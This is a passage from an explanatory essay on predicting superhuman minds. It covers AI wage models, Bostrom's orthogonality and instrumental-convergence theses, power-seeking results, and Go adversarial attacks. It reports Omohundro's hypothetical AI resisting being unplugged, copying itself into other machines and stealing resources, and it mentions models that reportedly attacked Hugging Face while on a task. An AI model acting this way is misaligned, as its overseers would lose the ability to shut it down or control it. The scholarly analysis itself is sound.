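where *Q* is the computing power of machines, *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human workers and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Wages total *A* × *H*, and workers' share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). With *A* = 1 and *H* = 100, growth looks like this:

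| Machine computing power | Total output | Total wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages stop rising with output, but they do not fall. Restrepo cites an estimate that the economy might eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second. The share of eight billion workers would then be less than one part in 10²⁶, and almost all income would go to the owners of the computers.

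Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before machines could do any of their work, because they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If they could earn more there than outside, a competitive economy would already have moved them there. He admits that the argument fails if production also needs some other scarce resource, because the people in the zone would have to outbid those using machines for it.

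Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue this point further in *Discussion*. Rare earth minerals might limit growth however much computing power there is, and people may want some things, such as sport, precisely because humans do them. They add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so completing it could leave them worse off even if his theorem is correct.

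Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* shows how a scarce resource could lower wages. Its formula for output is *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ*W*ᶜ, where *L* is labour (including machines that can do any job), *K* is capital, *W* is land, *A* is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. If the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour alone cuts the wage by 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage only halves, because only land has not grown. Technology that doubled productivity would then make up the loss.

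An Epoch AI essay predicts that technology will keep wages up, perhaps for many years. But productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, so innovation must slow down eventually. After that, growing numbers of machines would raise the price of land and energy. In the past, wages could not stay below what people need to live, because workers died and the resulting shortage of labour pushed wages back up. Machines that run on less energy than a person needs would remove that floor. The essay puts the chance of wages falling below human subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

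The formula doesn't give these probabilities, and small changes to it greatly affect the result. With the exponents above and no new technology, for wages to fall fiftyfold, labour would have to grow 18,000-fold if capital stayed fixed. If capital grew as fast as labour, labour would have to grow about 10¹⁷-fold. The probabilities are the author's guesses about which of these scenarios will occur.

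Some economists answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, meaning that they give up less by doing it than machines would. Epoch AI accepts this but points out that comparative advantage guarantees only that people could gain by trading, not that they could earn enough to eat.

Low wages don't necessarily make people poor. Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but that humans would still consume far more than that because they would own assets. Hanson told io9 that people without assets might or might not receive charity. These models may therefore predict wages fairly well without predicting how most people will live, which depends on who owns the machines and whether that ownership lasts.

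### More's "Surge"

The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, drew on economics in his 1998 comment to predict "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that AI would reach human level, but doubted that far greater intelligence would follow quickly, or that it would transform the world within weeks if it did. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation, would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

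The time needed for experiments could limit how much faster thinking speeds up research. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of thinking and one of experiments. A mind that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in about five minutes, but the project would still take a year. Tenfold faster progress would be dramatic, but it would not by itself put the world beyond anyone's understanding.

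In his argument, More assumes that a superhuman mind would need the same experiments as we do. It might manage with fewer by choosing them better, run many at once or replace some with simulations. It could also build its own laboratories and robots and stop depending on slow partners. More himself made an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics and nanotechnology. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he hoped for a slow one, which he said would be far safer.

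Restrepo's model gives More some support. If computers also do scientific research and new ideas get steadily harder to find, growth in the model speeds up but does not explode. If computing power grows by 30 per cent a year, output might grow by 40 per cent. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. If machines also designed the chips and built the factories, computing power could grow faster and faster, and his model would not rule out an explosion. Thompson and colleagues think the growth of computing power may instead slow. They report that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance relative to price fell from 48 per cent around 2000 to 8 per cent by 2013.

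### What each prediction depends on

These predictions are not equally secure:

| Prediction | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| No signals faster than light, and no copies of unknown quantum states | Relativity and quantum mechanics hold |
| At most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second from a kilogram | Quantum mechanics holds, and a kilogram contains no more energy than *mc*² |
| Nobody pays a person more than an equally good machine would cost | Buyers are free to choose and do not care who does the work |
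| Em wages fall to near the cost of hardware | Copying is cheap, some ems are willing, and no cartel or government stops them |
| Workers' share of income falls towards zero | Machines can do all essential work, and computing power keeps growing |
| Human wages fall below subsistence | Land or energy stays scarce, and innovation fails to make up for it |
| A colonization wave spreads through space | At least one powerful agent wants to expand, and nobody prevents it |
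| Change comes as a surge | Superhuman minds still need slow experiments and slow partners |

The predictions from physical limits are the most secure, since they do not depend on what anyone wants, but few people would change their plans because of them. The cap on wages is nearly as secure where its conditions hold, and it is more useful, because someone who expects machines to do every job at least as well as people has a good reason to acquire property and not rely only on wages. That counts against the strong opacity claim, provided that owning property still matters after the singularity.

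Hanson's prediction also requires separate workers who want to go on living and can refuse a job. If minds merged and divided as freely as Vinge imagined, or if a single mind controlled everything, there might be no labour market for his model to describe, though the physical limits would still apply.

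## Predictions from the goals of superhuman minds

What superhuman minds would build depends on their goals as well as on the limits set by physics. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom argued that we can foresee some of this even if we cannot follow their thoughts. People will create these minds, or become them, and so should be able to influence what they value.

### Bostrom's track hypothesis

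Bostrom's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The first superhuman minds will have their creators' values, unless somebody makes a serious mistake.
2. They will keep those values. People often assume that a clever enough being would revolt and choose a worthier goal, but Bostrom thought this was at most a law of human psychology, which a machine need not share.
3. Their technology will let them make the world fit what they value.
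4. So they will gradually arrange the matter within their reach into structures that contain as much as possible of what they value.

Bostrom called each such end state an attractor. On his "track hypothesis", the future contains several tracks, each leading to one attractor, and events that enter a track follow it to the end. To forecast the future, we would list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence is created, and work out what end state each implies. *Attractors and Values*, a mailing-list text, describes a similar "divergent track hypothesis", on which possible histories separate into a few clusters, and civilisations within a cluster head for the same goal by different routes. If this is right, we might predict the very distant future better than the next century, just as we can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will end up at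 the bottom without knowing how it will roll.

Bostrom admitted that it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter would best serve a given value. For example, we do not know what a universe containing as much pleasure as possible would look like. Even if we did, we might be unable to imagine how such pleasure would feel. He accepted that posthumans could in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would stop us from predicting much of their behaviour. His view is therefore compatible with the weak opacity claim but not the strong one.

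The first step now looks doubtful, even to Bostrom. In 1998, he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build a mind whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. But in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. If so, a forecaster has to consider goals that nobody holds as well as the values of influential people.

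The last step also assumes that minds want as much as possible of one thing. Most people value many things, and care less about each as they get more of it. Someone who loves music, hiking and her family does not want a world devoted only to hiking. A mind with values like hers might produce a varied world, which would be much harder to predict.

### Means that serve almost any goal

Bostrom's 2012 paper discusses three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. First, we might know what goal its designers gave it. Second, if it began as an emulated human brain, it might keep the original person's motives, although uploading or later enhancement could corrupt them. Third, even if we know almost nothing about its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, we might still predict some of the means it would use to achieve them. According to the *instrumental convergence* thesis,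 agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

Bostrom thought we might need this last method because he believed that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. If Bostrom is right, we cannot rely on superhuman minds to discover the ultimate good and act on it, as Yudkowsky hoped in 1998.

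The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. It can't play chess when unplugged, so it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He expected such a system to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. For example, if engineers gave it a revulsion at changing its own code, it might build another agent to run the improved code for it.

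Bostrom's list of common means is similar to Omohundro's, but he said more about the exceptions:

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy could do the work just as well |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would pursue those instead | Others will make deals only with an agent that truly values keeping its word |
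| Better thinking | Better decisions make success more likely | Good advice is available, or the extra ability costs too much |
| Better technology | The same inputs produce more of what the agent values | Developing it costs more than the agent would gain |
| More resources | Matter and energy can become computers, defences and much else | Rivals already own them, or the agent cannot collect them cheaply |

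The sea squirt is a natural example of the exception about thinking. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

An agent with a modest goal will not necessarily behave modestly. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to keep recounting them, because each count would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. It would stop only if using the resources had some drawback or it had a better use for them. Bostrom also used this kind of reasoning to support his 1998 prediction of a colonization wave. Once a superintelligence can build a probe that copies itself, it can reach a large part of the universe by launching just one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend it.

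Bostrom stressed that these arguments can predict what an agent will seek, but not what it will do. We might be confident that a superintelligence will want energy without knowing whether it will use sunlight, fusion or undiscovered physics. Although this prediction lacks the detail of a history, it is still useful because it suggests that a superintelligence might want resources that people own, such as land for solar panels.

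### A small decision tree

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, states the conclusion of their formal work in its title. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the agent as much reward as possible. By "power", they meant roughly having more options available.

A small example shows how keeping options open can pay off under most goals. Suppose an agent can either shut itself down or stay on. If it stays on, it can then choose to prove theorems, grow wheat or compose music. We know nothing about its rewards, so we treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings:

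| First choice | Outcomes it can lead to | Rankings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Off | 6 |
| Stay on | Theorems, wheat or music | 18 |

Staying on is the agent's best choice in three quarters of the cases, although none of its possible goals includes survival. If there were 99 things to do instead of three, staying on would be best in 99 per cent of cases.

But the tree favours staying on only because staying on leads to more options. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used a game of Russian roulette to show that the choice leading to more options can also be the more dangerous one. At each turn, the agent can take a safe exit, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with one chance in six of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose the game allows at most five pulls. The agent then has six plans, from no pulls to five,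 and only one of them begins with the safe exit. If its unknown desires make each plan equally likely to be its favourite, it will probably start by pulling the trigger, because more choices come after that. An agent that planned to pull it five times would have only a (5/6)⁵ chance of surviving, or about 40 per cent.

Gallow also objected to how such models describe outcomes. In my tree of four outcomes above, which is the kind of simplified picture he says Turner and colleagues start from, the agent cares only about where it ends up. A real agent might also care about what it does to get there. One that loves calculating pi may not want to stop for long enough to take over a power station, even if it could calculate faster afterwards.

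### What random desires would favour

Gallow mainly argued against a conclusion in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine. He thought Bostrom had confused what is useful to have with what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he does not try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

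To find out what is worth pursuing, Gallow assumed that an agent's desires are drawn at random. We have no reason to expect the agent to like one possible world more than another, and we can't infer how much it likes one from how much it likes another. He proved that in a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing. But he found three biases in choices with more options or several stages.

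An agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose it can choose one certain outcome or either of two lotteries, each with 100 equally likely outcomes. It may love or hate the certain outcome, but it will probably feel lukewarm about both lotteries, because its likes and dislikes of their outcomes will mostly cancel out. If its desires follow a normal distribution, it picks the certain outcome about 48 per cent of the time and each lottery about 26 per cent. Gallow saw no reason to think that gaining resources or intelligence generally leaves less to chance. An agent that makes itself cleverer may find it harder to foresee what it will do next.

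Such an agent also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. The three possible results are *a* with its old desires, *b* with its old desires, and *a* with new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one it now likes best, it keeps its desires two times out of three. The remaining bias is towards having more choices later, as in the decision tree.

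Gallow pointed out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. Asked to pick a number up to a billion, people choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. He also proved that if an agent with random desires has *n* options and cares which one it takes, it has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given option. If one of three options is to get rid of people, the agent has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. With 21 options, that minimum falls to about one in a million.

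The best reply to Gallow is that desires drawn at random look very little like the goals that people would give a machine. If an agent's desires are random, knowing that it likes a world with a trillion digits of pi tells us nothing about whether it would like two trillion even more. But an agent built to calculate pi presumably wants more digits. Suppose it calculates a billion a day, and could double its speed by spending ten days building a second computer:

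| Time available | Digits if it starts at once | Digits if it builds first |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 15 billion | 10 billion |
| 1,000 days | 1,000 billion | 1,980 billion |

The agent has a good reason to acquire resources if it cares about the total over 1,000 days, but not if it has only 15. Gallow gives a similar example of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding anything would waste time. Omohundro (2013) wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* that most goals require resources and that having more usually leads to better outcomes. This claim is much more plausible for large, long-lasting goals than for errands.

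Gallow considered it a fair concern that training a machine for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, but he set this aside for the sake of argument. His results therefore count against predicting a superhuman mind's behaviour without knowing anything about its goals, but much less against predicting it from a rough idea of what those goals are and how far into the future they extend.

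### Minds with changing goals, or none

All these predictions assume that superhuman minds have goals. Gallow asked why a machine could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without desires, just as most of our technology now works without them. Vinge suggested in 1998 that we might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature, in which case we could hardly use its goals to predict its behaviour.

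Omohundro thought that agents would be pushed towards consistent goals because inconsistency wastes resources. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for any move it prefers. Starting in Memphis, it pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, losing $30. Rivals have a reason to find and exploit such weaknesses. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove even the weaknesses that nobody was exploiting yet.

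Bostrom was more cautious, arguing that an agent loses little by being somewhat inconsistent if it does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it, and that it saves the effort of removing the inconsistencies. The pressure towards consistency might therefore be much weaker for a mind with no rivals than for one with many competitors.

An AI may not need lasting goals of its own to behave as Omohundro predicted. If Brian Jackson was right that the OpenAI models which attacked Hugging Face were still working on a task people had given them, then a task and an obstacle were enough to produce this behavior. But we cannot infer from one incident whether such models would pursue the same goals in other situations, and a long-range forecast would depend on knowing that.

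A mind with clear goals might also change them. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions to his rule that agents protect their goals. For example, an agent might make itself value revenge, and let others see this, to deter attacks. Bostrom added that an agent might want to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. He compared this to people who decide to have a child although they don't especially like children, because they expect to love their own. Someone who knew only what these parents wanted beforehand would be bad at predicting the next twenty years of their lives.

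Vinge argued that minds which copy and merge would have no stable selves. In his paper, Bostrom accepted that a population of such minds might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate people. But he suggested that we could then keep track of goals instead of bodies or memories, an idea he credited to Chislenko. If a thousand programs merge and divide but all keep working towards the same end, we can still predict what they will try to achieve without deciding how many there are. This works only if the goals survive merging. When two minds with different goals merge, the result might pursue both, either or something new.

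### Many minds with different goals

The track hypothesis is simplest when one mind, or one group with shared values, controls everything. Bostrom called a superintelligence without serious rivals a singleton, and his strongest predictions about unlimited expansion apply to this case. Even a singleton might avoid some useful technologies. If it was unsure it would remain stable, for instance, it might not develop tools that would make rebellion easier.

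With several superhuman minds, we would also need to know how they would treat one another. An agent that starts late might find that others have already claimed everything within reach. Two agents that could inspect each other's goals might make binding agreements by changing those goals so that each wanted to keep its promise. Bostrom conceded that such strategic considerations are complicated "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". He added that a superintelligence might suspect it lives in a simulation run by another one, and would then have to guess what its simulator wanted.

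Knowing each mind's goal would not be enough to predict the outcome when several minds interact. Suppose one mind wants to make paperclips, another wants to compute digits of pi, and they are equally strong. They might divide the galaxy in half, or design a computer made of paperclips that satisfies both fairly well. They might also fight, and use most of the matter they both wanted to make weapons.

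## Evidence on whether people can follow minds stronger than their own

In 1998, Vinge and his critics had little evidence besides analogies for how much a weaker mind can know about a stronger one. Researchers have since studied the question directly in chess and Go, where programs now play far better than any human. Someone watching a stronger player can try to predict the winner, predict the next move, or understand a move after seeing it. People can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

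### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way she will turn at any junction, but you can be confident of arriving because you know that she wants to get you there and is able to. He applies the same reasoning to Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to distinguish Kasparov's likely moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster, so his belief that Kasparov was the better player was a belief about who would win.

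Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for our state of mind about a program we think is stronger than we are. As we become surer that it is stronger, we become less able to predict its exact actions but more confident that it will reach its goal. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves without a machine's help, because anyone who could predict them all could play as well by copying them. The programmers still knew that it would try to win. Yampolskiy (2019) claims to have proved that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Even if his proof is sound, people might still predict such actions roughly, or some of the time.

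Chess ratings let us put numbers on the difference. If one player's Elo rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives 64 per cent, the figure in *Depth of Satisficing* (2015). A lead of 800 points gives 100/101, or about 0.99.

We can measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In a game without draws, the uncertainty about the winner is −*E* log₂ *E* − (1 − *E*) log₂(1 − *E*):

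| Rating lead | Expected score | Uncertainty about the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

If the stronger player has 30 legal moves and we think them equally likely, our uncertainty about the next move is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. That is about sixty times our uncertainty about who will win when one player is rated 800 points higher. A decent player can usually predict moves better than this, but someone who gave one move a 50 per cent chance and spread the rest evenly over the other 29 would still have about 3.4 bits of uncertainty.

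A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* objected that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, and that we can predict the result of that game too. Arbital illustrates the difference with "RandomBlue", a player that chooses each move at random, using the same probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's moves. You are equally unsure what either will do next, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably better than you realized if Deep Blue makes it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

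Your confidence about the result therefore comes from knowing what the player wants and how good it is at getting it, not from your beliefs about single moves. Another reader found this unsurprising, because a thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at 20°C even though nobody can say when the heating will come on. He added that we trust Kasparov to win because of his record. The first superhuman mind would have no such record for most of what it did, and we might be unsure of its goals. Under Vingean uncertainty, we could then predict only that it would probably get what it wanted, whatever that was.

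### How weaker players beat superhuman Go programs

Even a long record can mislead. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) rates the program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and every human below 3,900. By the formula above, the best human should win at most about one game in 1,600 against it.

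In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, only to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, because KataGo does not detect the danger in time. The adversary still won 72 per cent of the games when KataGo searched ten million positions before every move.

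The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Ratings rank all players on a single scale, so they can't represent this loop. Human experts also learned the adversary's strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs. A forecaster relying on ratings would have been almost certain that the humans would lose.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by training the program on positions that show the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained a new adversary, described in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), that won 56 per cent of its games against the network of May 2024, even when that network searched very deeply. They also tried their own defence, in which attacker and defender took turns to improve for nine rounds. A fresh adversary beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games at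 a moderate search depth, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another did not help either. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, which beginners can easily learn to defend against.

People can therefore understand something about a much stronger player that the player itself misses. But Wang and colleagues found this weakness by using a copy of KataGo they could query as often as they liked, not just by thinking about it. The copy also could not learn from its losses. A superhuman mind that noticed why it was losing, or that nobody could copy, would be much harder to study this way.

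### How often people find the machine's move

The argument about Deep Blue rules out predicting every move, but people can predict quite a lot of them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, all from the first 60 moves of a game, with the moves KataGo would have chosen. About 40 per cent matched, though many of those moves were presumably obvious. A professional who predicted that KataGo would make the same move he would might therefore be right about two times in five.

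The moves that an observer fails to predict can matter more than the ones they get right. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, AlphaGo surprised Lee and the commentators with the now famous move 37. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Someone who expected AlphaGo to play like a strong human would have predicted most of the game fairly well but missed move 37.

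### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Egan's and Deutsch's arguments concern what people can understand in principle. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without seeing a human game, made it possible to test what strong players can learn in practice. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that the program uses and people do not:

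1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it had considered and rejected.
2. They searched its internal activity for a pattern that was stronger along the preferred line than along the others (or weaker, when the plan was to avoid something). They treated each such pattern as a concept.
3. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to a weaker version of AlphaZero with example positions.
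4. They discarded concepts that they could describe as well from human games as from AlphaZero's own.

They then gave the surviving concepts to four grandmasters as chess puzzles. Three of the four had ratings between 2700 and 2800. *Depth of Satisficing* counted only 45 players in the world above 2700. Each grandmaster first tried some puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

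| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but their counts imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they suggest. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general.

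The players' comments suggest that they understood some of AlphaZero's ideas. One grandmaster missed a plan that involved advancing a pawn sheltering AlphaZero's own king, but afterwards he explained what the moves achieved and called the pawn advance "not natural". In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Schut and colleagues reported that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another. The researchers suspected that these players had learned the concept but trusted their old habits more.

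The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that the weaker program had been able to learn. This requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Many of those were probably familiar ideas or ones that apply in only a single position, but any that no human could learn may well have been removed too.

### What professional Go players learned

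Go professionals have had years to learn from superhuman programs. Shin and colleagues scored every move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the move KataGo would have chosen. Human play hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved sharply once superhuman programs appeared.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. Play improved even among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also improved after move 20, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. They began to try new moves earlier in the game, and with more success. Before 2016, a new move lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards,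 the difference was about 0.1 points.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes other causes of these changes, such as better coaching, less likely. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The article also reports that decisions across the game became about two percentage points better within two years and then levelled off, and that younger players gained considerably more.

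Beheim found a smaller effect. In 118,000 professional games since 1600, AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the popularity of openings. But he studied only the first two moves, which are a very small part of what a player can learn. His results are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues if players kept most of their usual first moves and played better after them.

The gain of two percentage points is also small compared with the lead that programs have over people. Professionals have learned a good deal from superhuman programs but still have almost no chance against them in normal play. A person can understand many of a stronger player's moves without being able to find such moves during a game.

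### Reading concepts inside a program

AlphaZero could not explain its ideas to the grandmasters, so Schut and colleagues had to extract them from its neural network, which is the aim of a field called interpretability. Researchers often look inside a network for concepts they already have. For example, they record its internal activity on positions where White's king is in danger and on others where it is safe, then check whether they can tell the two apart from that activity alone. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found this way, although AlphaZero's training included nothing to make it think like a person.

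That is some evidence against a complete gap between human and machine minds. Two players of the same game may both need the idea of a threatened king, however differently they learned it. But a researcher can use this method only for concepts that somebody can already label, so it could miss whatever makes AlphaZero better than us even if it found every concept we share.

Schut and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from AlphaZero's own preferences. At one important layer of the network, AlphaZero's internal activity varied in 8,269 independent ways across its own games, against 7,857 across games between human grandmasters. The extra 5 per cent or so may include ideas that people lack. But the method finds only concepts that the network stores in a particularly simple form. It also does not describe them, so Schut and colleagues had to write their own descriptions, which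 they warned might not capture the concepts' full depth. They could relate one concept to familiar ones, such as gaining space on the board, but found it "not immediately clear" what its examples had in common.

Knowing all of AlphaZero's concepts would not be enough to predict its moves either. It chooses a move by searching ahead through many possible continuations, so a person would also have to carry out that search.

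### Checking a proof and understanding it

Mathematicians can be certain that a result is true without understanding why. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to check more than a thousand cases, too many to work through comfortably by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof-checking program verified every step. Hardly anyone now doubts the theorem, but many mathematicians still feel that the proof does not show why four colours are enough.

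AI systems have written proofs for programs to check and proofs for people to read. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in the formal language Lean. A program can check a Lean proof, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved Olympiad problems in ordinary mathematical prose, which human graders had to read. These proofs are little evidence of the limits of human understanding, since people had already solved all the problems.

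Formal checking would be more useful if a superhuman mind proved something that no human could. We could confirm the theorem and rely on it, for instance to design a bridge or a code, without understanding the proof. We would still have to check that the formal statement meant what we thought it did. We would also have to be able to state the theorem, so checking would not help with a result that depended on concepts no human has. To find out whether mathematicians had understood such a proof, we could test them as Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters, by asking them to apply its main idea to a new problem.

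### From board games to the world

A chess player chooses from a known list of legal moves, so a forecaster can give each move some probability and will never be completely surprised, however strong the player is. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Someone who gave move 37 a chance of 1 in 10,000 would have received about 13 bits. But nobody can list everything that a mind can do in the world. One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* expected a superhuman AI to act on concepts that he could not conceive of, and so could not give its actions any probability.

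A game's rules also define winning, and a program can play thousands of games in an afternoon to show how good it is. A government trying to predict what a superhuman mind would do about land ownership, for example, would have neither advantage. It could not replay the event with different opponents to look for a weakness like KataGo's.

The gap between weaker and stronger minds may be wider outside board games. Arbital notes that no mind can play a very simple game at a superhuman level if people already know the best moves. Most adults can force a draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent. Chess leaves much more room for a stronger mind to do something unexpected, and science, politics and war leave more still. AlphaZero's few strange but learnable ideas may therefore be a poor guide to how strange a strongly superhuman mind would be.

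In one respect, though, the evidence from board games may overstate how hard it would be to follow stronger minds. The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero only by example, and had to work out for themselves what a handful of positions had in common. A superhuman mind that knew our language could explain its ideas, answer questions and notice where a student had gone wrong. Since the grandmasters learned something without that help, people might learn much more with it, if the mind was willing to teach them.

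## Networks and human-machine teams as routes to superhuman intelligence

In 1993, Vinge wrote that intelligence amplification, in which people work with machines, was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. To build a mind from nothing, engineers would first have to understand human minds and then reproduce everything they are in machines. Amplification could instead start with human brains, which already solve the hardest problems. Vinge saw possible precedents in biology. Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms drive much of evolution.

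Vinge also thought amplification could arrive unnoticed, because most people working on it believed they were doing something else. Anyone who makes it easier to find or share information adds a little to natural intelligence. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. In a 1998 message that Finney and colleagues reproduce, he added that amplification might develop slowly, then explosively, and could "sneak up on us" out of research that had not seemed relevant.

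He doubted its safety partly because of human nature. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite" with instincts that evolved for deadly competition, while a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

Vinge listed several projects that could advance this route. One was an interface that people could use without sitting in one spot. He expected it to succeed because it made commercial sense, and billions of people now carry smartphones. He set a harder test for teams: they should be more effective than their members. If a machine does just as well without its human partner, any superhuman ability the pair has comes from AI rather than from amplifying human intelligence.

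### Human-computer chess teams

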